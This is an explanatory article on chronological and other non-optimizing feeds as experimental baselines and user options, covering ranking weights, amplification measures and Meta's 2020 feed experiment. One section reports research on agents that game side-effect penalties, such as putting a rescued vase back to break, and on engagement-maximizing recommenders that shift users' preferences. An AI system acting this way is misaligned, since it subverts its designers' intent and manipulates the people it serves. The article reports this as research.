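# Non-optimizing baselines as comparison conditions and user options for AI systems

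## What is a non-optimizing baseline, and what is it for?

A recommender system is software that selects and orders the items a user sees, such as posts on a social network, videos or news stories. On large social platforms, these systems mostly order items by how the user is likely to react to them. A non-optimizing baseline is a version of a service that does not choose its output to maximize a predicted user response. The usual example is the chronological feed, which shows posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first. Researchers use such baselines to find out how ranking affects people. Platforms also offer them as a setting.

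A baseline is needed because a platform's records alone cannot show whether its ranking changed a user's views. Suppose a woman reads a ranked feed every day for a year and ends the year thinking much worse of a political party. The platform has a record of every post it showed her and every post she tapped. Perhaps the ranking showed her hostile posts until her opinion shifted. Perhaps her opinion shifted first, after an argument with her brother, and the ranking changed because she began to follow angrier accounts. Or perhaps there was an election that year, and the opinions of people who never opened the app shifted too. Each of these explanations could leave much the same record. Telling them apart would require knowing what she would have come to think over the same year with a different feed, which the platform could not have recorded.

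### How engagement-based ranking works

Engagement-based ranking orders items by predicted clicks, likes, replies, viewing time or similar behavior. X, formerly Twitter, is a convenient example because the company has published much of its code. When a user opens the For You feed, the software first gathers candidate posts, about 1,700 in the 2025 version according to *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026). Some come from accounts the user follows. The software finds others, from accounts the user doesn't follow, using models of the user's interests and past interactions. Filters remove duplicates, posts the user has already seen and posts older than a set limit (48 hours in that version).

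A machine-learning model then takes the user's history of reactions and estimates, for each remaining post, the probability of each thing the user might do with it. The documentation that X (2026) published with its rewritten code lists fifteen such actions. Liking, replying, reposting and lingering are among them, and so are blocking, muting and reporting. The software combines the probabilities into one number, a weighted sum:

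score = w₁ × P(action 1) + w₂ × P(action 2) + … + w₁₅ × P(action 15)

Blocking, muting and reporting have negative weights, so a post that the user would probably report ranks lower. After some adjustments, for instance to keep one author from filling the page, the software sorts the posts by score, keeps the top ones and mixes in advertisements.

The weights matter a great deal. Hutchinson (2026), in *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies*, relays a reading of X's source code that weights a like at 0.5, a reply at around 5 and a share by copied link at around 20. The table below applies these weights to three posts from accounts the user follows, using invented probabilities.

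| Post | Age | P(like) | P(reply) | P(link copied) | Score | Place by score | Place by time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's holiday photo | 5 minutes | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.001 | 0.27 | 2 | 1 |
| A local paper's story on the town budget | 1 hour | 0.04 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.14 | 3 | 2 |
| A jibe at a politician | 6 hours | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.65 | 1 | 3 |

The jibe ranks last by time but first by score, even though the user is three times as likely to like the photo. Most of the jibe's score comes from the weight on replies. If the platform swapped the weights of likes and replies, the photo would score 1.53 and the jibe 0.74, with every prediction unchanged. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) distinguishes the forecasting task of predicting reactions from the platform's judgment about what each reaction is worth.

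That judgment also changes over time. In the code that Twitter released in 2023, a predicted reply had 27 times the weight of a predicted like (13.5 against 0.5). By Hutchinson's figures, the ratio is now about ten. Platforms tend to adjust such weights often, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* A study of "the algorithm" therefore covers only the version running during the months studied, and a later study of the same platform may cover a rather different one.

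### What counts as optimizing

Here, to optimize means to choose the output that scores highest on some prediction of the user's response. A practical test is whether the order of the posts would change if the predictions changed. It would in the ranked feed but not in a chronological feed, where the software sorts posts by time without predicting what the reader will do. The reader's clicks don't affect the chronological order, and the reader can change what appears only by following or unfollowing someone.

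Ordering posts by time still affects what users see. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026), for example, models time order as a feed in which each followed account gets visibility in proportion to how much it posts. The word "non-optimizing" refers only to how the software picks an order, not to the result.

A list of the week's most-liked posts is one borderline case. It uses no data about the particular reader, but past likes predict future ones fairly well, so a platform that displays the list to hold attention is still optimizing, only more crudely. A feed can avoid personal data without avoiding optimization, or the reverse.

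Reading the code is not enough to learn the effect of ranking, which is one reason to use a baseline. Bekavac and Mayer traced each decision back from X's finished timeline through a repository of roughly 615,000 lines. They found 13 points at which running code depends on a model, a list or a setting that X had not released, and they concluded that they could not say what effect any mechanism has on what users see. A complete release would help, but it would still not show how readers behave. The model's predictions depend on what a person did last month, which depends in part on what the feed showed her then.

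### Counterfactuals and random assignment

A counterfactual is what would have happened to the same people under the other condition. For the woman with the ranked feed, write Y(ranked) for her opinion of the party after a year of ranking and Y(time) for her opinion after the same year in time order. The effect of ranking on her is Y(ranked) − Y(time). She lives through only one version of the year, so nobody can observe that difference. Researchers can, however, estimate its average over many people, which is the average treatment effect:

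average treatment effect = average of [Y(ranked) − Y(time)]

Random assignment uses a coin flip or its software equivalent to decide which feed each person gets. Because the flip is unrelated to anyone's temper, politics or family quarrels, the two groups in a large sample are alike on average, even in ways nobody measured. Both groups also live through the same election. The time-order group can therefore stand in for what the ranked group would have been like without ranking. A platform can arrange this with little effort. X's system loads its ranking settings while it runs, and Bekavac and Mayer note that the values can differ between experiment groups.

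Suppose a platform takes 2,000 users whose hostility toward the opposing party averages 50 on a 100-point scale, and assigns 1,000 to a ranked feed and 1,000 to a time-ordered one. A year later, hostility averages 59 in the ranked group and 55 in the time-order group. Because hostility rose by 5 points without ranking, the ranked feed accounts for only 4 points of the ranked group's 9-point rise. Anyone who looked only at the ranked group would attribute all 9 points to ranking.

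Experiments on live platforms rarely keep the baseline and the treatment fully separate. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021) describes one in which Twitter gave its control group a reverse-chronological timeline. People in the treatment group who used the phone apps could turn ranking off by choosing "latest Tweets first" instead of "top Tweets first", and their feed then worked much like the control group's.

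Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 people in the invented ranked group do the same, while nobody in the time-order group can switch. Suppose also that these 200 are mild-tempered and finish the year at 45. For the whole group to average 59, the 800 who keep the ranked feed must average 62.5. An analyst could now make several comparisons.

| Comparison | Arithmetic | Apparent effect of ranking |
|---|---|---|
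| Ranked group, after minus before | 59 − 50 | 9 |
| People who kept ranking minus people who turned it off | 62.5 − 45 | 17.5 |
| People who kept ranking minus the whole time-order group | 62.5 − 55 | 7.5 |
| Everyone assigned to ranking minus everyone assigned to time order | 59 − 55 | 4 |

Only the bottom row compares the groups that the coin flip created. It gives the intention-to-treat effect, which is the difference between the groups as assigned, whether or not people complied. This effect is diluted because a fifth of the ranked group was not reading a ranked feed. If the assignment made no difference to the 200 who switched, all of the effect came from the other 80 percent, and ranking raised their hostility by an average of 4 ÷ 0.8 = 5 points. The average treatment effect for all 1,000 remains unknown, because it would include how the 200 would have responded to a feed they declined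 to read.

A researcher might get the figure of 17.5 from a survey on a platform where everybody picks their own feed, but most of it is due to temperament. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, describe the same problem in published research. Many studies found that emotional posts get more engagement, but that could happen because people follow emotional accounts, even if the ranking has no effect. Many people also thought that YouTube's recommendations led viewers down "rabbit holes" to extreme channels, until later studies found that viewers often arrived through external links and subscriptions.

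Comparing a ranked feed with a chronological one drawn from the accounts a reader already follows removes the choice of accounts as a factor. As Milli and colleagues also point out, the comparison still leaves open whether the reader wants the more emotional posts from those accounts but has no way to ask for them.

Random assignment makes a comparison sound for the people who volunteer for a study, but volunteers may differ from everyone else. One of the experiments that Meta and outside academics ran around the 2020 US election removed reshared posts from some people's feeds. Of those who saw the invitation, 1.3 percent took part. Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, reports that the control group spent 73 percent more time on Facebook each day than the average US user. The researchers weighted their results by predicted ideology, number of friends,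 days active and other traits to estimate an average effect for the wider population. Weighting can correct only for the traits it includes, so other differences between people who accept such an invitation and people who don't could still bias the estimate.

Platforms can avoid this because they can assign users without recruiting them. A holdout group is a set of randomly chosen users whom a platform keeps off a feature, sometimes for years, to measure the feature's effect. Several platforms have reported keeping long-term holdout groups on chronological feeds, according to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024). People in those groups spent substantially less time on the service and were less likely to keep using it, and the gap lasted for months or years.

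This is good evidence that ranking as a whole holds people's attention. It is weaker evidence about engagement prediction alone, because the ranked feeds had many other components and the "chronological" ones typically included quality filters and diversity rules. The platforms also measured only the people reading the feeds, so this kind of holdout doesn't measure how ranking changes what other people post.

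This also doesn't settle the case of the woman in the opening example, because an average effect of 4 points could mean 4 points for every reader, or 20 points for a fifth of them and no effect on the rest.

### Two separate jobs

Twitter at one time used chronological order both as the control condition in its experiment and as a user setting. *The 2021 RecSys Challenge Dataset* (2021), a paper on data from the platform, describes how users could choose to sort their timeline newest first or by predicted value to them. The two uses have quite different requirements, though they are easy to confuse because the feed on the screen was nearly the same.

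A comparison condition should stay fixed for the length of the study and, as far as possible, differ from the ranked feed only in the ranking. Researchers must assign people to it at random, and those people do not have to like it. Posts in random order could serve, though hardly anyone would choose to read them. A user setting has to be easy enough to find, keep switched on and benefit from, but it does not need to isolate a cause. A feed that ranks posts by what readers say they want to see might suit many people better than chronological order, but it would still be optimizing, for a different target.

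So a baseline that works well in an experiment may still be a poor option for users, and an experimental result does not settle whether to offer it. For example, the finding that people in chronological holdouts spend less time on the service doesn't show whether they were glad to have the time back or gave up because they weren't seeing news of their friends. The finding also describes people whom a platform assigned to time order, and people who choose it may respond differently. In the invented experiment, the switch attracted the 200 mildest users and did nothing for the 800 whom ranking had made more hostile.

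Even if an experiment found that ranking had no effect on anyone's opinions, there would still be a reason to offer users a non-optimizing setting. A person might not want a company to predict her reactions and arrange her reading accordingly. The EU's Digital Services Act, for example, gives users of very large platforms a right to an option without profiling.

The two uses can also interfere with each other. Each person who uses the switch stops receiving the feed she was randomly assigned, which shrinks the intention-to-treat effect. If 800 of the 1,000 people in the ranked group had turned ranking off, and ranking still added 5 points to the hostility of the other 200, the average difference between the groups would have been 1 point.

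## Is any comparison feed neutral?

A feed that makes no predictions still has to put some posts above others, and most readers stop well before the end, so any ordering rule gives some authors more readers than another rule would. At least six kinds of comparison feed are plausible, and each helps answer a somewhat different question.

### What each kind of feed favors

A chronological feed favors accounts that post often. If a woman follows nine friends who each post once a day and a news outlet that posts 41 times a day, the outlet supplies 82 percent of the posts in her feed. The feed also favors accounts that post just before she opens the app, because newer posts push older ones down regardless of quality, as *Platform architecture determines whether recommendation algorithms can shape information quality* (2026) points out. Stray, Thorburn and Bengani note in *What Will "Amplification"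 Mean in Court?* (2022) that chronological order has no defense against spam.

*Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues, 2025) offers some evidence on which accounts gain from chronological order. It uses the ranked and chronological Twitter feeds that Milli and colleagues collected from the same people in February 2023, and reports how many of 188 left-leaning and 188 right-leaning participants saw each account. Six of the ten most widely seen accounts in the chronological feeds belonged to news organizations, and none of those six made the top ten in the ranked feeds. Elon Musk's account came first in both, reaching 94 participants in the chronological feeds and 179 in the ranked ones. News organizations have many followers and also post often, so posting frequency is probably only part of the explanation. The chronological feeds also divided more sharply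 by party, presumably because they reflected whom people had chosen to follow.

Comparing a ranked feed with a chronological one shows what ranking changes for someone who follows the same accounts in both. The comparison makes sense on a service built around following. On Facebook, someone would first have to decide whether the chronological feed should include posts from groups or posts that friends have commented on. Stray and colleagues observe that on YouTube or Spotify, a list of every new upload would be close to useless.

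Proportional display gives each account the same share of the feed as its share of the available posts. A random draw from those posts does the same on average. Both still favor frequent posters, but the hour of posting no longer matters. They suit studies of which available posts a ranking selects. A random draw from everything on a platform, rather than from followed accounts, also removes the effect of the reader's choices and favors the most commonly uploaded kinds of content. Researchers have tried a random feed on an Indian video platform.

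A most-popular feed favors posts that do well early, because a place at the top brings the views that keep a post there. Which posts rise also depends on how the platform measures popularity. For Reddit's r/popular page, *Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media* (2025) reports that total comments, recent comments and recent votes most increased a post's odds of staying near the top. Posts can draw comments because people are arguing as well as because they like the post. *No Perfect Solution to Platform Profiling Under Digital Services Act* (Pershan and McCrosky, 2023) reports that TikTok chose popular videos for the non-personalized version of its main feed that it announced for EU users. Comparing a personalized feed with a most-popular feed shows the effect of using data about the individual user in addition to data about what is popular overall.

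An editor's selection is not neutral, because it favors whatever the editor considers important and probably also the sources the editor already knows. Stray and colleagues mention that even the BBC acknowledges it unavoidably amplifies ideas by reporting on them. An editor's selection would still be the right comparison for someone asking how automated selection differs from professional judgment.

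The last candidate is an empty page, which YouTube shows to some users. Compared with no recommendations, every recommended post gains exposure. Lazar (2024), in *Lecture II*, gives the example of a noticeboard outside a village store, which amplifies everyone who pins a notice there relative to a village without one. This comparison measures the effect of the whole service rather than that of its ranking. An empty page also favors people who can reach an audience by other means, such as a newspaper column or a mailing list.

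### Measuring amplification

Amplification is how much more often a system shows some content than a stated baseline would. Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi (2023), in *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems*, measured it against proportional display. For a group of accounts G, among all the accounts F that a person follows, their formula is:

a(G) = [(shown_G ÷ published_G) ÷ (shown_F ÷ published_F) − 1] × 100%

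Here shown_G ÷ published_G is the share of G's posts that appeared on the person's screen, and shown_F ÷ published_F is the corresponding share for everyone she follows. A result of zero means G's posts appeared in proportion to how many it published.

Suppose the accounts a woman follows publish 1,000 posts, and her ranked feed shows her 100 of them. Group G, perhaps sports reporters, wrote 200 of the 1,000 posts and 30 of the 100 she saw. The feed showed her 15 percent of G's posts, compared with 10 percent of all posts, so the ranking amplified G by 50 percent. Now suppose there was a match that evening, and G wrote 35 of the newest 100 posts. The ranked feed's 30 posts from G are then fewer than she would have seen in time order.

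| Baseline | Posts from G among 100 | Amplification of G by the ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional display | 20 | 30 ÷ 20 − 1 = +50% |
| Random draw from the 1,000 posts | 20 on average | about +50% |
| Time order | 35 | 30 ÷ 35 − 1 = −14% |
| Empty page | 0 | no finite value |

Both +50 percent and −14 percent are correct. Time order would have amplified G by 75 percent compared with proportional display (35 posts instead of 20), and the ranked feed reduced that amplification.

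Bouchaud and colleagues applied their formula to 463 volunteers who installed a browser extension that recorded their Twitter feeds in early 2023. The ranking amplified posts by 162 percent when they came from accounts that averaged fewer than 1.4 posts a week, and reduced their visibility by 22 percent when they came from accounts that averaged more than ten a day. Similarly, *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* fitted a model to Italian Twitter data and found that visibility rose with posting, but less than proportionally.

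Whether Twitter favored quiet accounts depends on what counts as a fair share. At the rates that Bouchaud and colleagues found, an account with 70 posts a week would appear about 21 times as often as an account with one. That is well below the 70 times that a share in proportion to posting would give, so by that standard Twitter favored quiet accounts. But if each followed account should appear equally often, Twitter heavily favored the busy ones.

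The study's result for toxic posts, meaning insults, threats and obscenities, probably depends less on the baseline. Such posts were 49 percent more common in participants' timelines than among all posts from the accounts they followed. A comparison with a chronological feed should give a similar result, unless people post insults mainly in the hours just before participants read their feeds. However, the participants were all volunteers who used Twitter on desktop, so the figure may not hold for Twitter users in general.

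Bouchaud and colleagues describe their formula as equivalent to the one in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, by Huszár and colleagues, but from the reader's side instead of the author's. The two have the same form, a ratio minus one, but the baselines differ. When Twitter introduced its ranked timeline in 2016, it kept a random 1 percent of accounts on time order and followed a random 4 percent as a treatment group. The control group was still running in 2020, with nearly 2 million daily active accounts. For a set of posts T on a given day, the formula is:

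a(T) = [(ranked-group users who saw T + 1) ÷ (4 × time-order users who saw T + 4) − 1] × 100%

Multiplying by 4 corrects for group sizes, and the added 1 and 4 prevent division by zero. A user "saw" T if at least half the area of any post in T stayed on screen for half a second.

Huszár and colleagues used this formula to study 3,634 accounts belonging to legislators in seven countries, from April to August 2020. Ranking amplified every major party they examined, in some cases by more than 200 percent. That could not happen under proportional display, where one group can gain only if another loses. (In the example above, the accounts outside G wrote 800 posts and got 70 shown, which is −12.5 percent.) It can happen here because the formula counts people reached, and the ranked timeline could show a politician's posts to people who didn't follow them.

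In six of the seven countries, the largest mainstream party of the right gained more than its counterpart on the left. The gap was widest in Canada, where the Conservatives gained 167 percent and the Liberals 43 percent. In the United Kingdom, the Conservatives gained 176 percent and Labour 112 percent. Germany showed no statistically significant difference.

Yet when Huszár and colleagues calculated amplification for individual politicians, they found no significant association with party. Both results can be true because audiences overlap. Suppose ranking doubles the reach of each of four politicians from 100 people to 200. Two belong to party A and reach the same 100 people in chronological feeds but separate audiences in ranked feeds. Their party's combined reach goes from 100 to 400, an amplification of 300 percent. The other two belong to party B and have separate audiences in both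 feeds, so their party's combined reach goes from 200 to 400, an amplification of 100 percent. Whether ranking favored party A therefore depends on whether one measures each politician's reach or the party's combined reach.

These numbers describe Twitter in 2020, before it became X and rewrote its ranking code. The study measured the reach of posts, not their effect on opinions. Because people with chronological feeds still saw posts shared by people with ranked feeds, the two groups were probably more alike than if they had been completely isolated from each other. Huszár and colleagues therefore think they underestimated the effect.

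### When the baseline begins

Time order and proportional display both take the reader's list of followed accounts as given, but she may have found many of those accounts through a ranked feed. Lum and Lazovich (2023), in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *The Myth of the Algorithm*, demonstrate the problem with a simulation. In every round, each of 100 accounts posts a random number that represents its current interest. The software shows each account the posts closest to its own number, but gives a few arbitrarily chosen accounts a bonus. Each account then has a 5 percent chance of following each author it was shown.

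After 50 rounds, the simulation compared the favored accounts' exposure in ranked feeds with their exposure in chronological feeds. When the bonus had stayed the same throughout, the comparison detected no amplification, however large the bonus, because the favored accounts had gained so many followers that they dominated the chronological feeds too. If the software had given no bonus during those 50 rounds, the same comparison would have shown a large bonus as roughly a fourfold advantage. When the software gave a large bonus in the past and a small one at the end, the favored accounts seemed to be at a disadvantage. Real people don't follow accounts at random, so the size of the error in practice is unknown, but the effect of past ranking on chronological feeds seems hard to avoid.

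The control group in the study by Huszár and colleagues partly avoids this problem, because its members never had a ranked home timeline that could shape whom they followed, though they still got personalized search results and suggestions of accounts to follow. The volunteers whom Bouchaud and colleagues studied had not been kept off the ranked timeline. Their feeds show how the ranking treated the accounts they were following by 2023, but not how they came to follow those accounts.

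AI safety researchers have run into a similar difficulty while trying to stop artificial agents from causing needless damage. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the agent's reward so that nobody has to list every kind of damage in advance:

total reward = task reward − β × (distance between the actual state and a baseline state)

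The number β sets how heavily side effects count. The baseline state could be the starting state, the world as it was when the agent began. In one of the small simulated worlds that Krakovna and colleagues used, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi toward a hungry person. Once the person eats it, the starting state cannot be restored. Under two of the three distance measures tested, agents therefore took the sushi off the belt, though it had nothing to do with their task.

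An inaction baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had never done anything. With this baseline, the agent has no reason to stop the person from eating the sushi, since the person would have eaten it anyway. But in another test, the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase that would otherwise fall off a belt and break. Several versions of the agent collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt to make the world match the baseline again.

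A stepwise inaction baseline is what would have happened if the agent had done nothing instead of its latest action, with everything before that unchanged. Agents with this baseline rescued the vase and then left it alone.

For a recommender system, the inaction baseline becomes the never-exposed baseline, which is the state a person would be in if the system had never acted on them. Stepwise inaction becomes the switch-off baseline, which is the state a person reaches if the system stops now and its past effects remain. To see how much the two can differ, take the invented experiment in which hostility toward the opposing party started at 50 and, after a year, averaged 59 with ranking and 55 in time order. Suppose the platform continues for another month and moves a random half of the ranked group to time order. At the end of that month, hostility averages 60 among people who kept ranking,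 58 among those moved to time order, and 55 among those who never had ranking.

| Baseline | Arithmetic | Apparent effect of ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | 60 − 50 | 10 |
| Never exposed | 60 − 55 | 5 |
| Switch-off | 60 − 58 | 2 |

The 3-point difference between the never-exposed and switch-off figures reflects effects of the first year that a month without ranking did not undo. An experiment that takes longtime users off a ranked feed for a few weeks can detect only the 2 points. That is the relevant number for a person wondering what another month of ranking would do to her, but it could badly mislead someone asking what years of ranking have done to a country's politics.

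The switch-off baseline can also make the system look better than it is. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving on a winding road, where doing nothing means a crash. Compared with a crash, spilling coffee in the car counts as harmless. Feeds could have a milder version of this problem. A person who has relied on ranking for years may have stopped updating the list of accounts she follows, so almost any ranked feed would look good next to the one she'd get by switching off.

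A never-exposed group has to exist from the start, and few platforms keep one. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) propose a way to estimate such effects before a new system goes live. They train a model on records of what earlier systems showed people and what those people chose, to infer each person's preferences and how these change. They then simulate how the same people would respond to the new system.

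Carroll and colleagues also need an estimate of how preferences would have changed without steering. Ideally, this would describe a person who could see and take in all content. No such person exists, so they use a recommender that shows random items, and they call the resulting changes "natural preference shifts". They score the items people choose under the new system twice, first by people's preferences at the time and then by the preferences the same people would have had with random items. A large gap between the scores suggests that the system has changed what people want to suit what it shows them.

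In Carroll and colleagues' simulation, a system trained to maximize long-run engagement scored 7.49 when judged by the preferences users had while using it, but −1.09 when judged by the preferences they would have had with random recommendations. When the researchers penalized the system for moving people away from their initial and "natural" preferences, the scores became 5.28 and 4.57. The penalty reduced engagement somewhat but removed most of the gap between the two scores.

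Carroll and colleagues simulated all the users, in a setting they designed so that the system would gain from manipulating them. Their method also requires an assumption about how choices reflect preferences, which is hard to check with real people. The word "natural" is questionable too, because the simulated users' preferences drifted even under random recommendations, in the opposite direction from where the engagement-driven systems pushed them.

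### Does a comparison need a neutral baseline?

The case that no neutral baseline exists is strong. In *Filtered for You*, a study of TikTok and Instagram during the 2025 German election, Weinmann, Denkovski and Giannaccini write that no piece of content has a "natural" position in a newsfeed. Every order favors somebody, and even a simple feed uses follow lists and like counts that are partly products of earlier ranking. Lazar doubts that it even makes sense to ask how widely a post would have spread without any intervention by the platform, so that hypothetical doesn't help much as a baseline either.

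A comparison needs a stated baseline, but that baseline doesn't have to be neutral. Stray and colleagues suggest that, instead of calling a post "amplified", people should name two systems and state what percentage more people the post reached in one than it would have in the other. Whether such a statement is true doesn't depend on what anyone thinks of the second system. Similarly, medical researchers can test a drug against a placebo or against the standard treatment, and each comparison gives a useful answer to a different question.

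This reply seems right for measurement, but it is less satisfying when the dispute is about bias. A platform accused of promoting group G could truthfully cite the −14 percent, while its critics could cite the +50 percent. Choosing between those figures requires a view about what authors and readers are owed, which no experiment can supply. The Protecting Americans from Dangerous Algorithms Act, a proposed US law, would have exempted feeds sorted by time, alphabet, average rating, number of views or chance. This is a reasonable list of orders that a user can understand, but those orders can still favor some groups over others.

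Some questions may not need a comparison feed. Lum and Lazovich suggest counting how many people see overtly harmful content. To assess fairness between authors, they would measure how unequally a platform spreads exposure and, separately, how satisfied its readers are. *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* (2023) defines a topic as amplified if people who place little value on it keep consuming it. This definition is closer to many critics' concerns, but using it requires finding out what people value, which is harder than counting posts.

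Researchers who need a comparison feed can guard against convenient choices by naming the baseline before they see the results and by reporting results for more than one baseline. They can also publish the raw counts. In the example of the 1,000 posts, readers can work out both percentages if they know how many posts G published, how many appeared and how many were among the newest 100.

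## What changed when Facebook and Instagram users got chronological feeds?

In autumn 2020, Meta gave some Facebook and Instagram users chronological feeds instead of ranked ones for three months. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, found that these users spent less time on the platforms and saw a different mix of posts, but that their political attitudes did not measurably change. Critics later pointed out that Meta had altered the ranked feed, which was the comparison condition, during the study.

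### The experiment

Meta recruited American adults through survey invitations at the top of their feeds. Those who agreed answered up to five surveys, shared records of their activity on the platform and let the researchers track some of their internet use elsewhere. About 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users took part, according to Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023). From 24 September to 23 December 2020, which included the presidential election on 3 November, a randomly chosen part of each sample saw the newest posts first. The control group kept the usual ranked feed.

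Meta's researchers worked on the study with outside academics. Meta could reject a proposed design only on legal, privacy or practical grounds, and the academic lead authors had the final say over the text, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*. Michael Wagner, a professor the project asked to evaluate the collaboration, called the studies rigorous. According to Iyer, he also thought Meta had set the agenda in ways that reduced the researchers' independence.

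### What people did and saw

People in the control group spent 73 percent more time on Facebook each day than the average US user, while those in the chronological group spent 37 percent more. The chronological feed therefore cut their time on Facebook by about a fifth (1.37 ÷ 1.73 = 0.79). The chronological group also liked, commented and reshared less.

Some of that time went to other apps. Over the whole study, people with chronological feeds spent 2.19 more hours on TikTok than the control group, an increase of 36 percent, and 5.63 more hours on YouTube, an increase of 20 percent. Together that is only about five minutes a day, but both services rank what they recommend, so the experiment compared a ranked feed with a chronological feed plus a little more ranking on other apps.

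The content of the feeds changed too. The third column below gives the average share of people's feeds, and the fourth gives the change under chronological order, both from the University of Texas at Austin. The last column is the product of the two, assuming the third column is the share in the ranked feed.

| Platform | Type of content | Average share | Change under time order | Implied chronological share |
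|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | Political | 13.5% | +15.2% | 15.6% |
| Facebook | From untrustworthy sources | 2.6% | +68.8% | 4.4% |
| Facebook | Uncivil | 3.2% | −43% | 1.8% |
| Instagram | Political | 5.3% | +4.8% | 5.6% |
| Instagram | From untrustworthy sources | 1.3% | +22.1% | 1.6% |
| Instagram | Uncivil | 1.6% | no decrease | – |

A source counted as untrustworthy if Meta's fact-checking partners had caught it posting falsehoods at least twice. Any source the fact-checkers missed counted as trustworthy, as UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026) points out. The partners published only about 300 US fact-checks in January 2020, though software then matched their verdicts to many more posts.

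These figures are shares of what people saw. People with chronological feeds spent a fifth less time on Facebook, so they probably saw less in total. If they scrolled at the same speed as the control group, they would have seen about a third more untrustworthy posts (1.688 × 0.79 = 1.33), even though the share of untrustworthy content rose by 69 percent. They would have seen about 9 percent fewer political posts, even though politics took up more of the feed.

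The chronological feed also reduced the share of posts from politically like-minded sources on Facebook, from 53.7 to 48.1 percent, and the share from sources on the other side, from 20.7 to 18.7 percent. Posts from moderate friends and sources with mixed audiences took their place. So the ranked feed had been showing people more posts from both sides, mostly from their own.

The chronological feed contained more untrustworthy material even though no algorithm was selecting posts to hold users' attention, probably in part because time order favors sources that post constantly. Iyer and Schroeder (2023) note in *What Can We Learn from the First Studies* that a Facebook feed can draw on every page a person follows, every group she has joined and every comment her friends make. They expect that a chronological feed of only friends' original posts would have performed very differently, and they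 doubt that time order is a reasonable baseline for strong claims about Facebook's algorithm unless researchers specify the pool of posts.

Untrustworthy content made up 4.4 percent of the chronological Facebook feed and 2.6 percent of the ranked one. This gap of 1.8 percentage points has circulated as two different percentages. The chronological share is 69 percent larger than the ranked share (1.8 ÷ 2.6), and the ranked share is 41 percent smaller than the chronological share (1.8 ÷ 4.4). Which percentage is quoted affects whether chronological order sounds dangerous or ranking sounds protective.

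### A control condition that changed

Many readers took the second message from the study. The political scientist Kevin Munger wrote that "The Algorithm" actively reduces political content and clickbait with no credibility, and he hoped the study would end what he saw as the wrong criticisms of the algorithm.

Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, objected that the algorithm Guess and colleagues studied was not Facebook's normal one. Meta had introduced 63 emergency changes, which its staff called "break glass" measures, to slow the spread of false and inflammatory posts around the election. Guess and colleagues did not report these changes.

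A staff draft for the House Select Committee (2023) that investigated the attack on the US Capitol gives dates for some of these measures. In October, Facebook began to demote posts that its software rated as possible hate speech and to limit the spread of links from new or unknown websites. On 5 November, it began to demote posts with phrases associated with claims of voter fraud, and posts from people who had repeatedly shared material that fact-checkers had rejected. On 7 November, it began to demote news from publishers with low quality scores and boost news from those with high scores. It weakened that measure in steps from 1 December and ended it on 10 December. Other measures in the list restricted comments or group recommendations and did not directly affect feed order.

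To estimate the combined effect, Bagchi and colleagues used a separate Meta dataset that counts views of links on Facebook. They sorted news outlets by their factual ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check. Between 3 November 2020 and 8 March 2021, untrustworthy outlets' share of news views was about 24 percent lower than in the rest of the year around the experiment.

Suppose the emergency measures caused this drop, reducing the ranked feed's share of untrustworthy content by 24 percent throughout the experiment without affecting the chronological feed. Without the measures, the ranked feed's share would have been 2.6 ÷ 0.76 = 3.4 percent. That is 22 percent less than the chronological feed's share, instead of 41 percent less. Measured relative to the ranked feed, the chronological feed would have had 28 percent more untrustworthy content, instead of 69 percent more. About half of the apparent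 benefit of ranking would therefore have come from temporary measures.

This calculation wrongly assumes that the cut applied on all 91 days of the experiment. The earliest start date in the committee's list is 4 October, ten days into the study, and the drop that Bagchi and colleagues measured begins on 3 November. The next table repeats the calculation for shorter periods, assuming that people saw the same number of posts each day.

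| Period in which the 24% cut applied | Days | Ranked share without the cut | Gap below the chronological share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 2.6% | 41% |
| While Facebook demoted low-quality news (7 November to 9 December) | 33 | 2.8% | 35% |
| From election day to the end of the study | 51 | 3.0% | 32% |
| The whole study | 91 | 3.4% | 22% |

Given these dates, a gap of 32 or 35 percent looks more plausible than 22 percent. But the cut may have started before election day. According to Iyer's summary, *The Diffusion and Reach of (Mis)Information on Facebook* (2024), another study from the same project, found that views of widely shared misinformation fell almost to zero in the two weeks before the election.

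The calculation also makes the doubtful assumption that the two measures of untrustworthy content match. Guess and colleagues counted all posts from sources that fact-checkers had flagged twice, including posts without links. Bagchi and colleagues counted views of news links that users had shared at least 100 times, and classified them by publisher. Some emergency measures targeted news publishers, so they could have reduced Bagchi and colleagues' measure much more than Guess and colleagues'. Others targeted repeat offenders and could have had the opposite effect. Bagchi and colleagues did get similar results with NewsGuard's ratings, but those also rate publishers.

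The 24 percent figure also comes from a comparison over time, without random assignment. Perhaps people turned to established news outlets during a contested election, which would have lowered the untrustworthy share under any algorithm. Or, as Bagchi and colleagues suggest, false election stories may have surged, in which case the emergency measures had a larger effect than the 24 percent shows. The untrustworthy share stayed low until March, even though Facebook switched off its main news-quality measure from 10 December to 13 January. Some measures never ended, so the emergency measures could still explain the drop, but the dates make it harder to attribute the drop to any particular change.

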